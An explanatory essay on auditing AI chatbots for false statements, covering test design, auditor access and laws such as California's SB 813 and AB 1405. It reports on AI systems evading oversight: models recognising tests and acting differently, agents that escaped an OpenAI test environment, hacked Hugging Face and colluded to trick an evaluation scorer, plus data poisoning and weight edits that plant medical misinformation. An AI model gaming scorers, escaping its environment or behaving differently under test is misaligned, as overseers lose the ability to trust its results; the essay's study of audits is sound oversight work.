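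This clustering matters to anyone who checks an answer by asking again. Across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall on the stricter measure came from questions that a model failed on all six tries, and about half from questions it failed only sometimes. Asking again can expose an intermittent error, because the answers will differ, but it makes a consistently wrong answer more convincing. Rewording the question is a better but incomplete check. When one of the 12 leading models failed anywhere in a group, it usually failed on only one wording.

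The 85.8% figure comes from a set of questions that is unusually hard for AI, because Kelly and colleagues kept only those that at least one earlier model had got wrong. It therefore does not estimate how reliable chatbots are in everyday use. Few of the questions test factual knowledge, and errors in reading images account for 73% of the wrong answers. The failures closest to hallucination are the 8% in which a model accepted a false premise or answered a familiar version of the question instead of the one asked.

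People make such mistakes too. Volunteers correctly answered 90.8% of the original questions in the final set, but when asked about an event that never happened, three of four named a real treaty.

A release test should include reworded versions of important questions and report how many questions the product failed at least once, as well as its average. Products with similar averages can differ greatly in consistency. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries but 29.4 points behind over 16 tries. A journalist who asks one question a week might hardly notice the difference, but a publisher that runs the same request on thousands of court files would, because it needs nearly all the results to be right.

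### The product people use

The testers in the 2024 election study reached the models through developer interfaces, which companies use to build models into their own software. Meta's Llama 2 falsely stated that Californians could vote by text message and described an invented service called "Vote by Text". An article in the Las Vegas Sun about the test acknowledges that answers from these interfaces do not always match those from the public chatbots. It also includes Meta's objection that "Llama 2 is a model for developers" and not something the public would use to ask about elections.

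Meta was right that the test did not measure what voters would see on a finished chatbot. But this is a weak defence of the model itself, because any company could have built a voter information service on the same interface, and its users might then have received the same invented answer.

A finished product can be much better than the model it is built on. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* announced that ChatGPT would show American users polling place and registration information from a partner, Democracy Works. ChatGPT can also search the web and link to its sources. Examiners who tested only the model would miss these features and would probably overstate how often voters get a wrong answer.

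A test can also make a product look more reliable than it is. Many models have a setting for how much they reason before answering, and more reasoning costs more. In Kelly and colleagues' tests, Claude Sonnet 5.5 failed about 8% of single tries at its highest setting and 21% at a low one. A developer could pass a test at the highest setting and then sell a cheaper product that uses the low one. For other models the setting made almost no difference, so examiners cannot apply a standard correction.

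Two people using the same product may also get different answers. Hsu reports in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* that researchers including Adam Berinsky are studying what chatbots tell voters, but consider it too early for firm conclusions about accuracy or bias. If answers do depend on a user's location or earlier conversations, examiners who use only new accounts in one city will miss answers that many customers get.

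The most direct remedy is to test through the public website or app, using accounts with varied locations and histories. This is slower than using a developer interface because many products limit automated use. Examiners could first put the same few hundred questions to both. If the results agree closely, they can run the rest of the test through the developer interface. Otherwise, they need to use the website or app.

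### Changes after release

A test result can also go out of date. Kelly and colleagues used Gemini 3.5 Flash while writing their questions, but by the time they began the main evaluation, Google had retired the model and was sending requests for it to Gemini 3.6 Flash. A company that had built and tested a product on the older model would by then have been selling a product based on the newer one, even if it had not changed its own software.

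Hidden instructions are even easier to change. Suppose people complain that the court chatbot says "I can't find that case" too often, and its developer adds an instruction to be as helpful as possible. The chatbot may start to guess, even though its model is still the one the examiners approved.

A chatbot's answers can change when it uses a search tool, even if the developer does nothing, because the web changes. For example, a court might move its records to a new site, leaving the chatbot to rely on an old news report.

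Examiners can retest after a change only if they know about it, so the developer would keep a dated log of changes. For small changes, a program could first run a few hundred standard questions, and a marked rise in errors would trigger a new official test. Running the same questions on a fixed schedule would also catch changes from the web or a supplier.

### When a model recognises a test

AI models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, so their behaviour in a test may not match their behaviour in use. Researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether models would continue a sabotage attempt already under way. They advised readers to interpret the results cautiously, partly because of this growing awareness. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that help people oversee AI systems are weakening.

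Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates AI systems, describes the worst case as a model that can deceive and recognise a test, and so might appear harmless during the test but act differently after release. Apollo wants outside evaluators to have white-box access, partly because a model may recognise a test without showing it in its written reasoning.

This evidence comes from alignment tests, which examine whether a model acts as its developer intends. It does not show that models make fewer false statements when they suspect a test. A model that never learned the date of a ruling cannot give that date just because it is being tested. But it could reason for longer or decline to answer more often when a question looks like part of a test, which would lower the measured error rate without any deception.

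For factual tests, examiners can easily reduce the risk by writing questions the way real users do. Users make typing errors, leave out context and change the subject, and they rarely ask 300 questions in the same format. Examiners can also compare the test results with a sample of real conversations. If the chatbot declines 20% of difficult questions in the test but only 5% of similar ones in normal use, the test result does not apply to normal use, whatever the cause.

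### Faults the test does not cover

A model can do well on every question in a test and still have a serious fault that the test doesn't cover. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* describes an experiment in which Alber and colleagues (2025) added medical misinformation to a language model's training data until it made up 0.001% of the total. Harmful answers to prompts designed to provoke them rose by 4.8%, but the model's scores on standard language benchmarks did not change.

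This result is more relevant to the concern about false statements than the 250-document study is, because the model produced harmful medical claims instead of gibberish. The attack was also cheap and technically simple. A developer relying on the benchmark scores would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

An attacker with access to a model can insert falsehoods without touching its training data. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* describes how researchers inserted false biomedical facts into a model by changing 1.1% of its weights. They tested the method on 1,025 such facts. The model repeated the falsehoods in its answers but performed as well as before on other biomedical tasks. Even a complete audit of the training data would have missed the falsehoods, because they were never in it.

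If someone alters a model in this way after the official test, the examiners can detect it by comparing a digital fingerprint of the model's file with the one they recorded during the test. This comparison cannot reveal a change made before the test, so the examiners also need to ask the model about the facts that would do the most harm if it got them wrong, such as the maximum doses of common drugs. They can test these facts thoroughly even though they cannot test every fact.

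Alber and colleagues also developed software to screen the model's answers. It compares medical claims with a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of established relationships between things such as drugs and diseases. The software caught 91.9% of the harmful content, and about four in five of its warnings were correct.

Those are good results, but as with data filters, false alarms are a problem if harmful content is rare. If half the material in the trial was harmful, the software must have wrongly flagged about a fifth of the harmless material. At that rate, about 4% of its warnings would be correct in a product where only one answer in 100 is harmful. A developer could still use such a screen to send flagged answers for a second check, but blocking them all would make the product much less useful. The screen also depends on a reliable database of the subject, which exists for medicine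 but not for the private lives of radio hosts.

### Monitoring after release

No test covers every fault, so someone needs to keep checking the product once people are using it. In the UK, AISI already tests leading AI systems before and after deployment to find weak safeguards and security risks, according to a government factsheet. Examiners could check for false statements on the same schedule.

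Suppose the court chatbot has a 1% error rate at release, and examiners grade 1,000 randomly chosen answers every week. They should expect about ten errors a week. If they investigate whenever they find 17 or more, they will have a false alarm in about 3% of weeks. If the true error rate doubles to 2%, they will have a 78% chance of noticing in the first week and about a 95% chance within two.

User complaints are a useful addition to testing but a poor substitute for it. Riehl knew that ChatGPT's story about Walters was suspect because he had the real court filing in front of him. A user without the filing might have believed the story and had no reason to report it. Complaints can still point examiners to rare and serious errors, which a sample of 1,000 answers would usually miss.

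Reading real conversations also raises a privacy problem, especially when people ask about their health or legal troubles. The developer could remove names before the examiners see the text, or ask some users to volunteer their conversations. Volunteers may ask different questions from other users, so the model's error rate in their conversations might not apply to everyone.

Researchers can also measure directly whether users end up misinformed. AISI found that about one in eight British voters used chatbots for information around the 2024 election. It also tested what people learned when they looked up political issues, and found that chatbots increased their knowledge roughly as much as ordinary search engines did. Search engines are a useful comparison because a voter without a chatbot would not have had a perfect source either. But the finding describes users as a group, and a small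 number could still have come away with a seriously false belief.

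## Who could carry out the audits and what access they need

Anyone with an account can test a chatbot's answers, but hardly anyone outside a leading developer can read its training data. A newspaper could run most of the test for the court chatbot on the day of its release, if the developer allowed a few thousand automated questions. The newspaper would need early access to run the test before release. It would need the developer's full cooperation, or a law compelling that cooperation, to search the training data for leaked test questions.

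### The candidates

| Candidate | Skill | Independence | Access to training data | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own staff | Know the system best | None | Full | Large |
| Accounting and consulting firms | Good with records and controls, weaker on models | Usually paid by the developer, sometimes for other work too | If the contract grants it | Very large |
| Specialist evaluators, such as METR | Good with models | Varies; most rely on developers for access | Rare | Small |
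| The EU's notified bodies | Good with product safety, newer to AI | Required by law | By right, if the assessment requires it | Limited to certain products |
| Government institutes and regulators | High in a few countries | Independent of developers, though not of politics | By right for the EU's AI Office | Small |
| Academics | High | Mostly good, though some depend on company money | Public datasets | Small and irregular |
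| Journalists | Better at finding cases than at measuring rates | Good | Public datasets and leaks | Small |

The Transparency Coalition, which backed the new American laws, predicts in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* that AI auditors will work like financial accounting firms. That model suits the parts of the job that are ordinary audit work, such as checking that every purchased dataset has a contract and every batch of labels has a review log. But an accounting firm would have to hire people who can judge whether a search for near-duplicates would catch a birthday restated in different words.

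METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, has a small staff who understand models but mostly see what developers agree to show them. Artificial Analysis already runs large tests of models' factual accuracy, but it examines only their outputs.

Notified bodies have a legal right to training data when their task requires it, but the AI Act gives them no role in approving a general chatbot. The AI Office can examine a developer's data during an inspection. The UK's AISI tests leading models before release, so it has the skills to run a factual test, although it focuses on security and loss of control.

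Academics and journalists have done much of the best public work so far, including the audits of LAION-5B and CommonPool and the tests of legal research tools and election answers. They could inspect those datasets because the creators had published them. They can examine only the outputs of commercial products, and a developer can suspend their accounts for testing too aggressively. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) proposed a "safe harbor", under which developers would commit not to suspend or sue researchers who test their products in good faith.

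Some companies now prefer embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the developer's offices. In September 2026, Anthropic announced such a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the choice as one between a few embedded evaluators with deep access and many outside auditors with more independence but less access. For false statements, a regulator could have embedded specialists search the data while a separate body with ordinary customer accounts writes the questions and measures the error rate.

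### California's new rules for auditors

On 9 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on who may audit AI. SB 813 creates an official status for expert auditors, and AB 1405 sets up a register.

The first law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to decide how an auditor can qualify as an "independent verification organization". Applicants must show that they are competent and submit the benchmarks and methods they intend to use. The agency must consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. It must also set procedures for suspending an organisation, for example over a conflict of interest or a lapse in cybersecurity. Each approved organisation must report annually on its methods and on any changes in funding that affect its independence.

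Audits under SB 813 are voluntary. Fox-Sowell (2026), in *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, refers to "new audit requirements", but the statute expressly allows developers to release a system without an audit. Its main incentive to get one is that, if someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit performed to one of the identified standards is relevant evidence, though not conclusive.

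An early version of the bill would have had courts presume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, leaving the injured person to prove otherwise, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). Lawmakers were right to drop that presumption, because a cybersecurity certificate is little evidence of whether a model invents drug doses. A court can now consider what the audit covered. Lawmakers also dropped a plan for a state standards commission. The commission, described in a July 2026 analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, would have written both minimum and advanced standards.

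AB 1405 applies to more auditors. Under the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the agency must open the register by 1 January 2029, and from that date only registered auditors may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit". To register, an auditor lists any certifications it holds, describes its procedures and explains the basis for any claim that those procedures are accurate. There is no examination, and the agency must state on its website that registration is not an endorsement.

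Registered auditors may not review their own work or audit a company in which they have an interest that would impair their judgement. Every report must disclose what the auditor did not assess and any important gaps in its access. Auditors must keep their evidence for at least ten years and may not punish employees who report violations.

Someone who was responsible for a system at a company must wait 12 months before auditing it. But an auditor may accept a job at the audited company the day after finishing the audit, as long as the two did not discuss the job during the audit. An earlier version of the bill required a 12-month wait before that move too.

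The law treats licensed accountants as meeting its requirements on reports and independence if they follow their profession's standards and the report covers the required subjects. The state's accountancy board investigates complaints against accountants and can discipline them. This easier route will help large firms enter the market, but the profession's general standards on competence do not cover how to test a language model.

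Neither law is likely to apply to a test for hallucinations. A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. No California law limits false statements by chatbots, so a benchmark company or newspaper that measures them would not have to register. The Transparency Coalition overstates the requirement when it says in its summary that unregistered people may not conduct "an AI audit." An auditor hired to check the procedures behind a developer's AB 2013 data summary would probably need to register.

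Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that OpenAI supported both laws, while the Business Software Alliance, an industry group, feared a separate Californian regime while national and international standards are still developing. SB 813 partly meets that objection by requiring the agency to align its criteria with existing standards where practicable, and to accept audits that companies have already commissioned for similar rules. The agency estimated that an earlier version of the registration scheme would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025). Auditors will pay registration fees, which may not exceed the reasonable cost of running the scheme.

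### Licences, and evaluators chosen by the state

Virginia may go further than a register and license independent AI auditors. HB 797 requires Virginia's Joint Commission on Technology and Science to study licensing and recommend legislation. The Transparency Coalition expects lawmakers to consider a bill in early 2027.

By contrast, evaluators would need no licence under a draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress and Politico published in October 2026. Safety advocates considered the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

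Licensing lets the state reject incompetent auditors before they start work, while a register like California's excludes them only after something has gone wrong. But there is no settled method for testing whether someone can audit a language model, and a badly designed licence could exclude the small specialist groups that know most about this work. For tests of factual accuracy, a regulator could give each applicant a model with known error rates and check how closely the applicant's measurements match those rates.

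Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced California's proposed Assure Act, AB 1, on 7 December 2026. According to her office's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), the state would assign embedded evaluators to developers that spend more than $100 million a year on research and development for the most advanced models, rather than let those developers choose their own. All developers of such models would have to assess them for catastrophic risk before release and before internal use. The state's Office of Emergency Services could issue emergency orders to contain an incident.

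In *RTFB*, Mowshowitz (2026) endorses the bill, expecting lawmakers to fix its technical problems, and notes that California's attorney general is a co-sponsor. Like the state's existing frontier law, the bill is about catastrophes. An evaluator already working inside a developer could easily be asked to measure hallucination rates too, but the bill's sponsors do not list that among the evaluator's duties.

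Congress could also block some of these plans. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) describes a draft Great American AI Act that would override state laws on AI model development for three years. No one had formally introduced the draft when the California bills appeared.

### Who chooses the auditor and who pays

In Illinois, the developer will hire its own auditor. SB 813 also lets auditors charge the companies they assess market rates, provided that payment doesn't depend on the result. That condition rules out the most obvious conflict of interest, but an auditor on a fixed fee still has a reason to please the company, because it hopes to be hired again next year.

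Letting the developer choose the auditor also makes it easier to shop around for a passing result. Suppose an unreliable product has a 10% chance of passing with any one auditor. If the developer can quietly try three auditors and publish the best result, the chance of at least one pass rises to about 27%. Requiring every audit to be registered before it begins would expose this.

Some evaluators, such as METR, have a policy of not letting companies pay for their reports. This protects their judgement but leaves them dependent on donors, and the arrangement would be hard to extend to every developer that sells a chatbot. A levy on developers could pay for the work instead, with a regulator assigning auditors for fixed terms. Auditors would then have to please the regulator, which is risky if officials choose auditors based on price or politics.

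AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, is a non-profit that develops methods and standards for auditing but does not sell audits. Its founder, Miles Brundage, used to lead policy research at OpenAI. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, proposes four "AI Assurance Levels", which range from time-limited examinations of particular systems to continuous checks of a company, using methods meant to work even if the company tries to deceive its auditors. The paper also calls for secure access to confidential information and safeguards for auditors' independence.

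Levels like these would help buyers, since "independently audited" can otherwise mean anything from a week of interviews to a full search of the data. AVERI's proposals concern safety and security, so buyers still couldn't use a level to judge how often the product generates made-up information.

### Six days at OpenAI

A recent inquiry shows how much a developer can restrict even a skilled, unpaid investigator. In July 2026, AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks on their own, escaped from an OpenAI test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing data and models. The agents had coordinated through a message board that OpenAI had not authorised. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to investigate.

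*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a total of six days' work at OpenAI's premises. According to Goyal and colleagues, the three investigators could pursue only seven questions agreed in advance, could not query the main model involved, and had to let OpenAI remove any non-public information from their report. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says OpenAI asked them to review only 7 to 13 July, but their published report gives its scope as 26 June to 13 July. OpenAI described the rest of the incident itself.

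The inquiry was still useful. SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* summarises the inquiry's findings that much of the message board activity was about tricking the automated scorer of a hacking test, and that the attack grew out of this work. The investigators took no fee, but used about $400,000 of OpenAI credits to run AI models. A small organisation would have struggled to get through so much material in the time without that help.

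The ban on queries was probably the most serious restriction for anyone who wanted to know how often the agents would repeat their behavior. Investigators can learn what the agents did by reading the logs, but estimating how often it would happen again requires recreating the situation and running the model many times. Under the same terms, investigators looking into the accusation against Mark Walters could have read Riehl's conversation but could not have tried a hundred other links.

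Questions agreed in advance can also steer an audit away from a product's weak points. A developer might accept questions about documents that users paste in but decline those about links. Wijk and colleagues handled the redactions well by stating that, apart from what they noted in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. Readers have to trust them, but at least know that the investigators saw the missing parts and considered the effect of removing them.

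### How much access improves an audit

Auditors usually ask for more access, and developers usually resist. Goyal and colleagues measured how much access helps auditors compared with more queries and more computing power, which are easier to obtain.

The researchers used probes as auditors. These were small neural networks trained to answer an audit question from information about another model. At the lowest level of access, a probe received only the model's output. At the next level, it also received the probabilities behind the output. Higher levels added the numbers in the model's hidden layers, the stages of calculation between input and output, starting with the layer nearest the output. The researchers also varied the number of queries and the size of the probe, a proxy for computing power, and ran each combination 64 times.

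| Task | Models audited | Queries | Size of probe, in parameters | What helped most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating a fairness gap | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 per estimate | 500 to 200,000 | Queries and computing power |
| Detecting swapped answers | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 per model | 500 to 100,000 | Access |
| Detecting lies | 4 language models | 100 to 3,000 per model | About 1,200 to 30,000 | Access to one hidden layer |

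The fairness gap is the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups, such as men and women. On a scale from 0 to 1, more queries cut the average error in estimating this gap by 0.04 to 0.10 for all but the smaller probes, while more access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The model's outputs already contain the information needed to calculate the gap.

In the second task, a dishonest developer received a query, ran the model on a different input and reported that answer. A probe given only the model's yes-or-no prediction did no better than guessing, however many queries it used. Access to the probabilities and hidden layers made the swap easier to detect, and the layer nearest the input added information that later layers had lost. Using more than about 100 queries per model helped little.

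A chatbot developer could cheat in a similar way by giving examiners answers from a more expensive model than the one customers use. Goyal and colleagues did not test this. Examiners can make this cheating much harder without internal access by using ordinary customer accounts that the developer cannot identify as theirs.

### Detecting lies

For the third task, the researchers used conversations with four open models from Mistral, Google, Meta and Alibaba, with 24 billion to 72 billion parameters. A user asked whether a statement was true, and the model had a hidden instruction either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply counted as a lie only if the model had been instructed to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise got right. The researchers gave the probe the question and the reply but not the hidden instruction.

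The researchers scored each probe by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen lie a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest reply. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1.

| | No hidden layers | One hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 conversations | About 0.73 | 0.92 |
| 3,000 conversations | 0.90 | 0.98 |

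These are averages, and the 0.73 is calculated from the reported gain. Using one hidden layer helped slightly more than adding 2,900 conversations, and the best result needed both. Deeper layers added 0.01 or less each. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035 with 3,000 conversations.

How much access helped depended on the model. With only the text of the reply, probes scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma and 0.78 on Mistral's model. Full access added 0.08 for Gemma and 0.21 for Mistral. Mistral's was also the only model for which more conversations could make up for the missing layers. If a law set the level of access based on a trial on Gemma, it might therefore give auditors too little access to other models.

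The probes did much worse on kinds of lie absent from their training data. With full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, meaning the probe ranked about one pair in three wrongly. The new lies included denying knowledge to a user who had stated a harmful purpose and making a false claim about the model's own character. On another group of lies, in which models changed an answer under pressure, the probes for Meta's and Mistral's models scored 0.49 and 0.47, no better than guessing. More data often made these results slightly worse, and for some lies so did more access. The probes had probably learned details of the original exercise, such as traces of the instruction to deceive.

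As with data filters, false alarms could still outnumber real detections if lies were rare, even at a score of 0.98.

The study may also understate what an auditor can do. Goyal and colleagues note that other methods might do better with the same resources. The largest lie-detecting probe had only 30,000 parameters, so the finding that computing power helps little does not apply to an auditor who can use advanced AI models to examine the evidence, as the Hugging Face investigators could.

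### Why a lie detector will not find hallucinations

Under the study's definition, a model can lie only about something it otherwise answers correctly. The probe checks for signs that the model is departing from its usual answer. When a chatbot invents a stranger's birthday, it has no correct answer to depart from, so those signs may be missing and the probe could classify the hallucination as honest.

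For example, this study would not have counted ChatGPT's false story about Walters as a lie, but knowing that would not have made the story any more reliable.

An auditor could train a different probe on correct and incorrect answers given in good faith, which might help find questions on which the model is guessing. But the drop from 0.99 to 0.67 suggests that the probe would need testing on new subjects, since one trained on birthdays might fail on court rulings.

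The fairness result is a better guide than the lie result for measuring how often a product makes false statements. An error rate is also an average over outputs, so a few thousand well-chosen questions should be more useful than access to the hidden layers. Internal access is useful when examiners want to know why the errors occur, or whether the model behaves differently because it detects a test.

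### Access to the training data

Goyal and colleagues did not include training data in their experiments, but they cite an exercise that suggests it is useful. Researchers gave a model a hidden objective and asked teams to find it. A team with the model's weights and training data succeeded, while a team that could only send queries did not.

The data an auditor needs for a hallucination audit depends on the question. The auditor needs to search the whole collection to calculate the singleton rate or look for leaked test questions. To check whether post-training examples reward guessing, the auditor needs both the examples and the base model. A list of sources can show that a collection has little on tax law, but not how much of that material survived filtering.

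Developers have several reasons to refuse to give auditors their training data. The choice and mixture of sources is commercially valuable, and xAI made trade secrets a central argument in its lawsuit against California's disclosure law. The data may also contain personal information, like the passports and job applications in CommonPool, and every extra copy increases the risk of a leak. Copyright can also prevent sharing, because a licence to train on a newspaper's archive may not allow the developer to give the archive to an auditor.

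Even a large text dataset is practical to copy. A collection of 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), at about four bytes each, takes up 60 terabytes, which would take about five and a half days to copy over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. Searching it for paraphrased facts is much more work, and video collections are far larger.

On-site inspection deals with most of these objections. Illinois will let companies require their auditors to inspect documents on site. For a dataset, the auditor could write a search program, run it on the developer's computers and leave with only the counts and a few approved extracts. To estimate a singleton rate, for example, the auditor would need to take away just the number of sampled facts that appeared once. People would still have to check a sample of the matches on site.

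The auditor should also be able to change the search after seeing the first results. If a sample contains hundreds of pages from one unfamiliar health site, the auditor should be able to look at that site next. A list of searches agreed in advance would prevent this.

### Proving that the audited data were the data used

Even with on-site access, a developer could show the auditor a cleaned copy of the data and train the model on a different copy.

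The simplest safeguard is to record fingerprints of the documents before training begins. A program computes a short code for every document, then keeps combining the codes in pairs until only one remains. The developer gives this final code to the regulator. If anyone later alters a single document, the final code will no longer match. The developer can also prove that a particular document belongs to a collection of a billion by revealing about 30 intermediate codes, without showing any other document.

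This proves that the collection has not changed since the developer registered it, but not that the developer trained the model on that collection or added no other data.

An auditor can check a developer's record of a training run by repeating part of the training. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) developed methods for this in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*. The developer saves copies of the model at regular intervals, together with the order of the data. The auditor picks some intervals at random, starts from the saved copy, trains on the recorded data and checks that the result is close to the next saved copy.

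Repeating the whole training run would take as much computing as the original, so the auditor has to sample. Suppose a run has 1,000 intervals and the auditor repeats 50, using about 5% of the original computing. If the developer used undeclared data in ten intervals, the auditor has about a 40% chance of picking at least one of them. A few hidden documents would be harder to detect even in the right interval, because the auditor has to allow for slight differences in results between chips. This method is therefore better at exposing a large undeclared source than at finding 250 planted pages.

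Cryptography offers a stronger guarantee. With a zero-knowledge proof, a developer can prove that a calculation was done correctly without revealing the data that went into it. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) used such proofs to show that a model resulted from training on a registered dataset. The developer could then prove its answers to questions about the data. The paper's examples were image classifiers and simple recommendation systems. Producing the proofs takes far more computing than the training itself, so the method is currently impractical for leading language models.

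Secure hardware is a more practical option for large models. Some processors can run a program in a sealed area of memory and sign a statement containing fingerprints of the program and the data it ran on. If all the chips in a training run did this, the auditor could compare the signed fingerprints with the registered ones. The auditor would have to trust the chips' manufacturer and the security of their design. The developer would have to plan for this before training, since nobody can add the signatures afterwards.

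## Whether making audits and tests compulsory reduces harm

The case for compulsory audits and tests rests on four claims: developers know more than users about their products' errors, the market rewards accuracy too little, outside checks change what companies do, and the benefits exceed the costs. No law yet sets a pass mark for a chatbot's false statements, so there is no direct evidence of what a pass mark would achieve. The nearest evidence comes from two earlier mandates, one for hiring software in New York City and one for large online platforms in the EU.

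### Knowledge and incentives

A developer can see its training data, its own test results and complaints from all its users, while a user sees only their own conversations. Outsiders already publish error rates for leading models, and most chatbots carry a warning, as critics of a mandate can point out. But the published rates usually describe a model answering a fixed set of questions, not the product people use, and the warnings give no error rate. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) collected these warnings in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* and found them easy to miss. For example, Microsoft compared Bing to a research assistant but warned elsewhere that it would sometimes misrepresent the information it found.

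Experience doesn't help users much to spot false answers either, because they read just like true ones. Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023), in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, point out that models support invented crimes with invented quotations that they attribute to reputable newspapers.

A better objection is that developers may not know their error rates. A company that has never measured how often its chatbot invents the contents of a link has no error rate to disclose. This is a reason to require tests as well as disclosure.

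Accuracy, as measured by Artificial Analysis' factual test, has improved quickly without a mandate. Wachter and colleagues argue that truthfulness competes with other goals, such as helpfulness, profit and customer adoption, but competition rewards accuracy when someone measures it and customers care about the result.

Customer choice works less well as a safeguard when the person harmed is not the customer. Mark Walters did not ask ChatGPT about himself, so he could not have protected himself by choosing a better chatbot. Customers also can't pay to avoid errors they never notice, such as a slightly wrong drug dose. The argument for a mandate is therefore strongest for harm to third parties and for errors that are hard to detect, and weak for code that fails as soon as the customer runs it.

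### New York City's hiring law

New York City began enforcing Local Law 144 in July 2023. An employer may use certain automated tools to screen job candidates only if an independent auditor has tested the tools for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The auditor compares how often a tool selects people of different races and sexes. If it selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the "impact ratio" for women is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum.

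*Null Compliance* (2024) reports that 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and the required notices to candidates from 13. Nobody could tell how many of the others were breaking the law, New York City's Local Law 144, because it covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement, and employers decide whether theirs do. An employer can avoid the law by giving the tool's score no more weight than some other criterion. The paper calls this situation "null compliance" and concludes that the investigation could not establish whether the law was reducing discrimination or increasing it.

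Enforcement was also weak. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the New York State Comptroller's December 2025 audit of the city agency responsible. The agency had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The staff also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, and 75% never reached the agency. The agency has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints.

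The audits had serious gaps. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) examined all 116 audits they could find, which employers and vendors had published in 44 reports. 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. About 16% of the reports used test data instead of real applications, and in some cases the auditor produced the applicants' scores with a random number generator.

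Missing data could change the results considerably. Most of the published impact ratios were above 0.8, but 70% of them could have been below 0.8 if all the applicants of unknown race or sex had belonged to the group in question. Under the milder assumption that these applicants resembled the others, the figure was 28%.

A Local Law 144 audit examines a tool's output, so it is closer to validation testing than to a dataset audit. It is also easier than testing a chatbot, because the auditor can count selected applicants and doesn't have to judge whether answers are true. The city still left auditors a lot of discretion. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that they decide how to access the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

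Most employers rent these tools, and neither they nor their auditors usually have access to the vendor's training data. A company that builds a chatbot on another developer's model is in the same position. A mandate for chatbots would need to define its scope by facts an outsider can check, such as whether the public can use the product. It would also need a public archive of audits, which Gerchick and colleagues recommend because some employers replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address.

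### Audits of large platforms in the EU

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) applies its strictest rules to online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Among other obligations, their operators must assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as the spread of illegal content and harm to elections or public health. Each company must pay for an independent audit every year, and the auditor gives a positive, positive-with-comments or negative opinion on each obligation. *Doing Audits Right?* (Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues, 2025) explains that the company must then act on the faults the auditor finds and document what it has done.

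KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the first two rounds:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Services with published audits | 19 | 23 |
| Services with a negative overall opinion | 16 | 19 |
| Positive opinions on individual obligations | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

The fall in negative opinions may partly reflect better conduct. KPMG, which carries out some of these audits, reports that negative opinions on recommender systems, the software that chooses what users see, disappeared in 2025. But the second round included four new services, and the percentages leave out obligations on which the auditor reached no conclusion. If an auditor gives a negative opinion one year and reaches no conclusion the next, the figures improve even if the company has changed nothing.

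The social network X shows that this is a real possibility. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, reports that X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, was the only auditor to give negative opinions on the management of systemic risks. X declined to follow FTI's recommendations on those risks and hired another firm, BDO, for the second round. BDO gave no conclusion on obligations that the European Commission was investigating.

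In the first round of DSA audits, auditors withheld opinions on systemic risks for Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and AliExpress. An industry group that includes BDO, EY, Deloitte and KPMG had recommended this practice because the Commission might hold evidence the auditor had not seen. As a result, audits provide the least information where regulators have most reason for concern. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, counts 14 provisions that EY left out of its Facebook audit and finds no legal basis for the omissions.

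Holznagel also found that EY, KPMG and Deloitte explicitly declined to give any assurance about the design, operation and monitoring of the platforms' algorithms. If a chatbot's auditor did the same, the report would cover the company's procedures but not the model.

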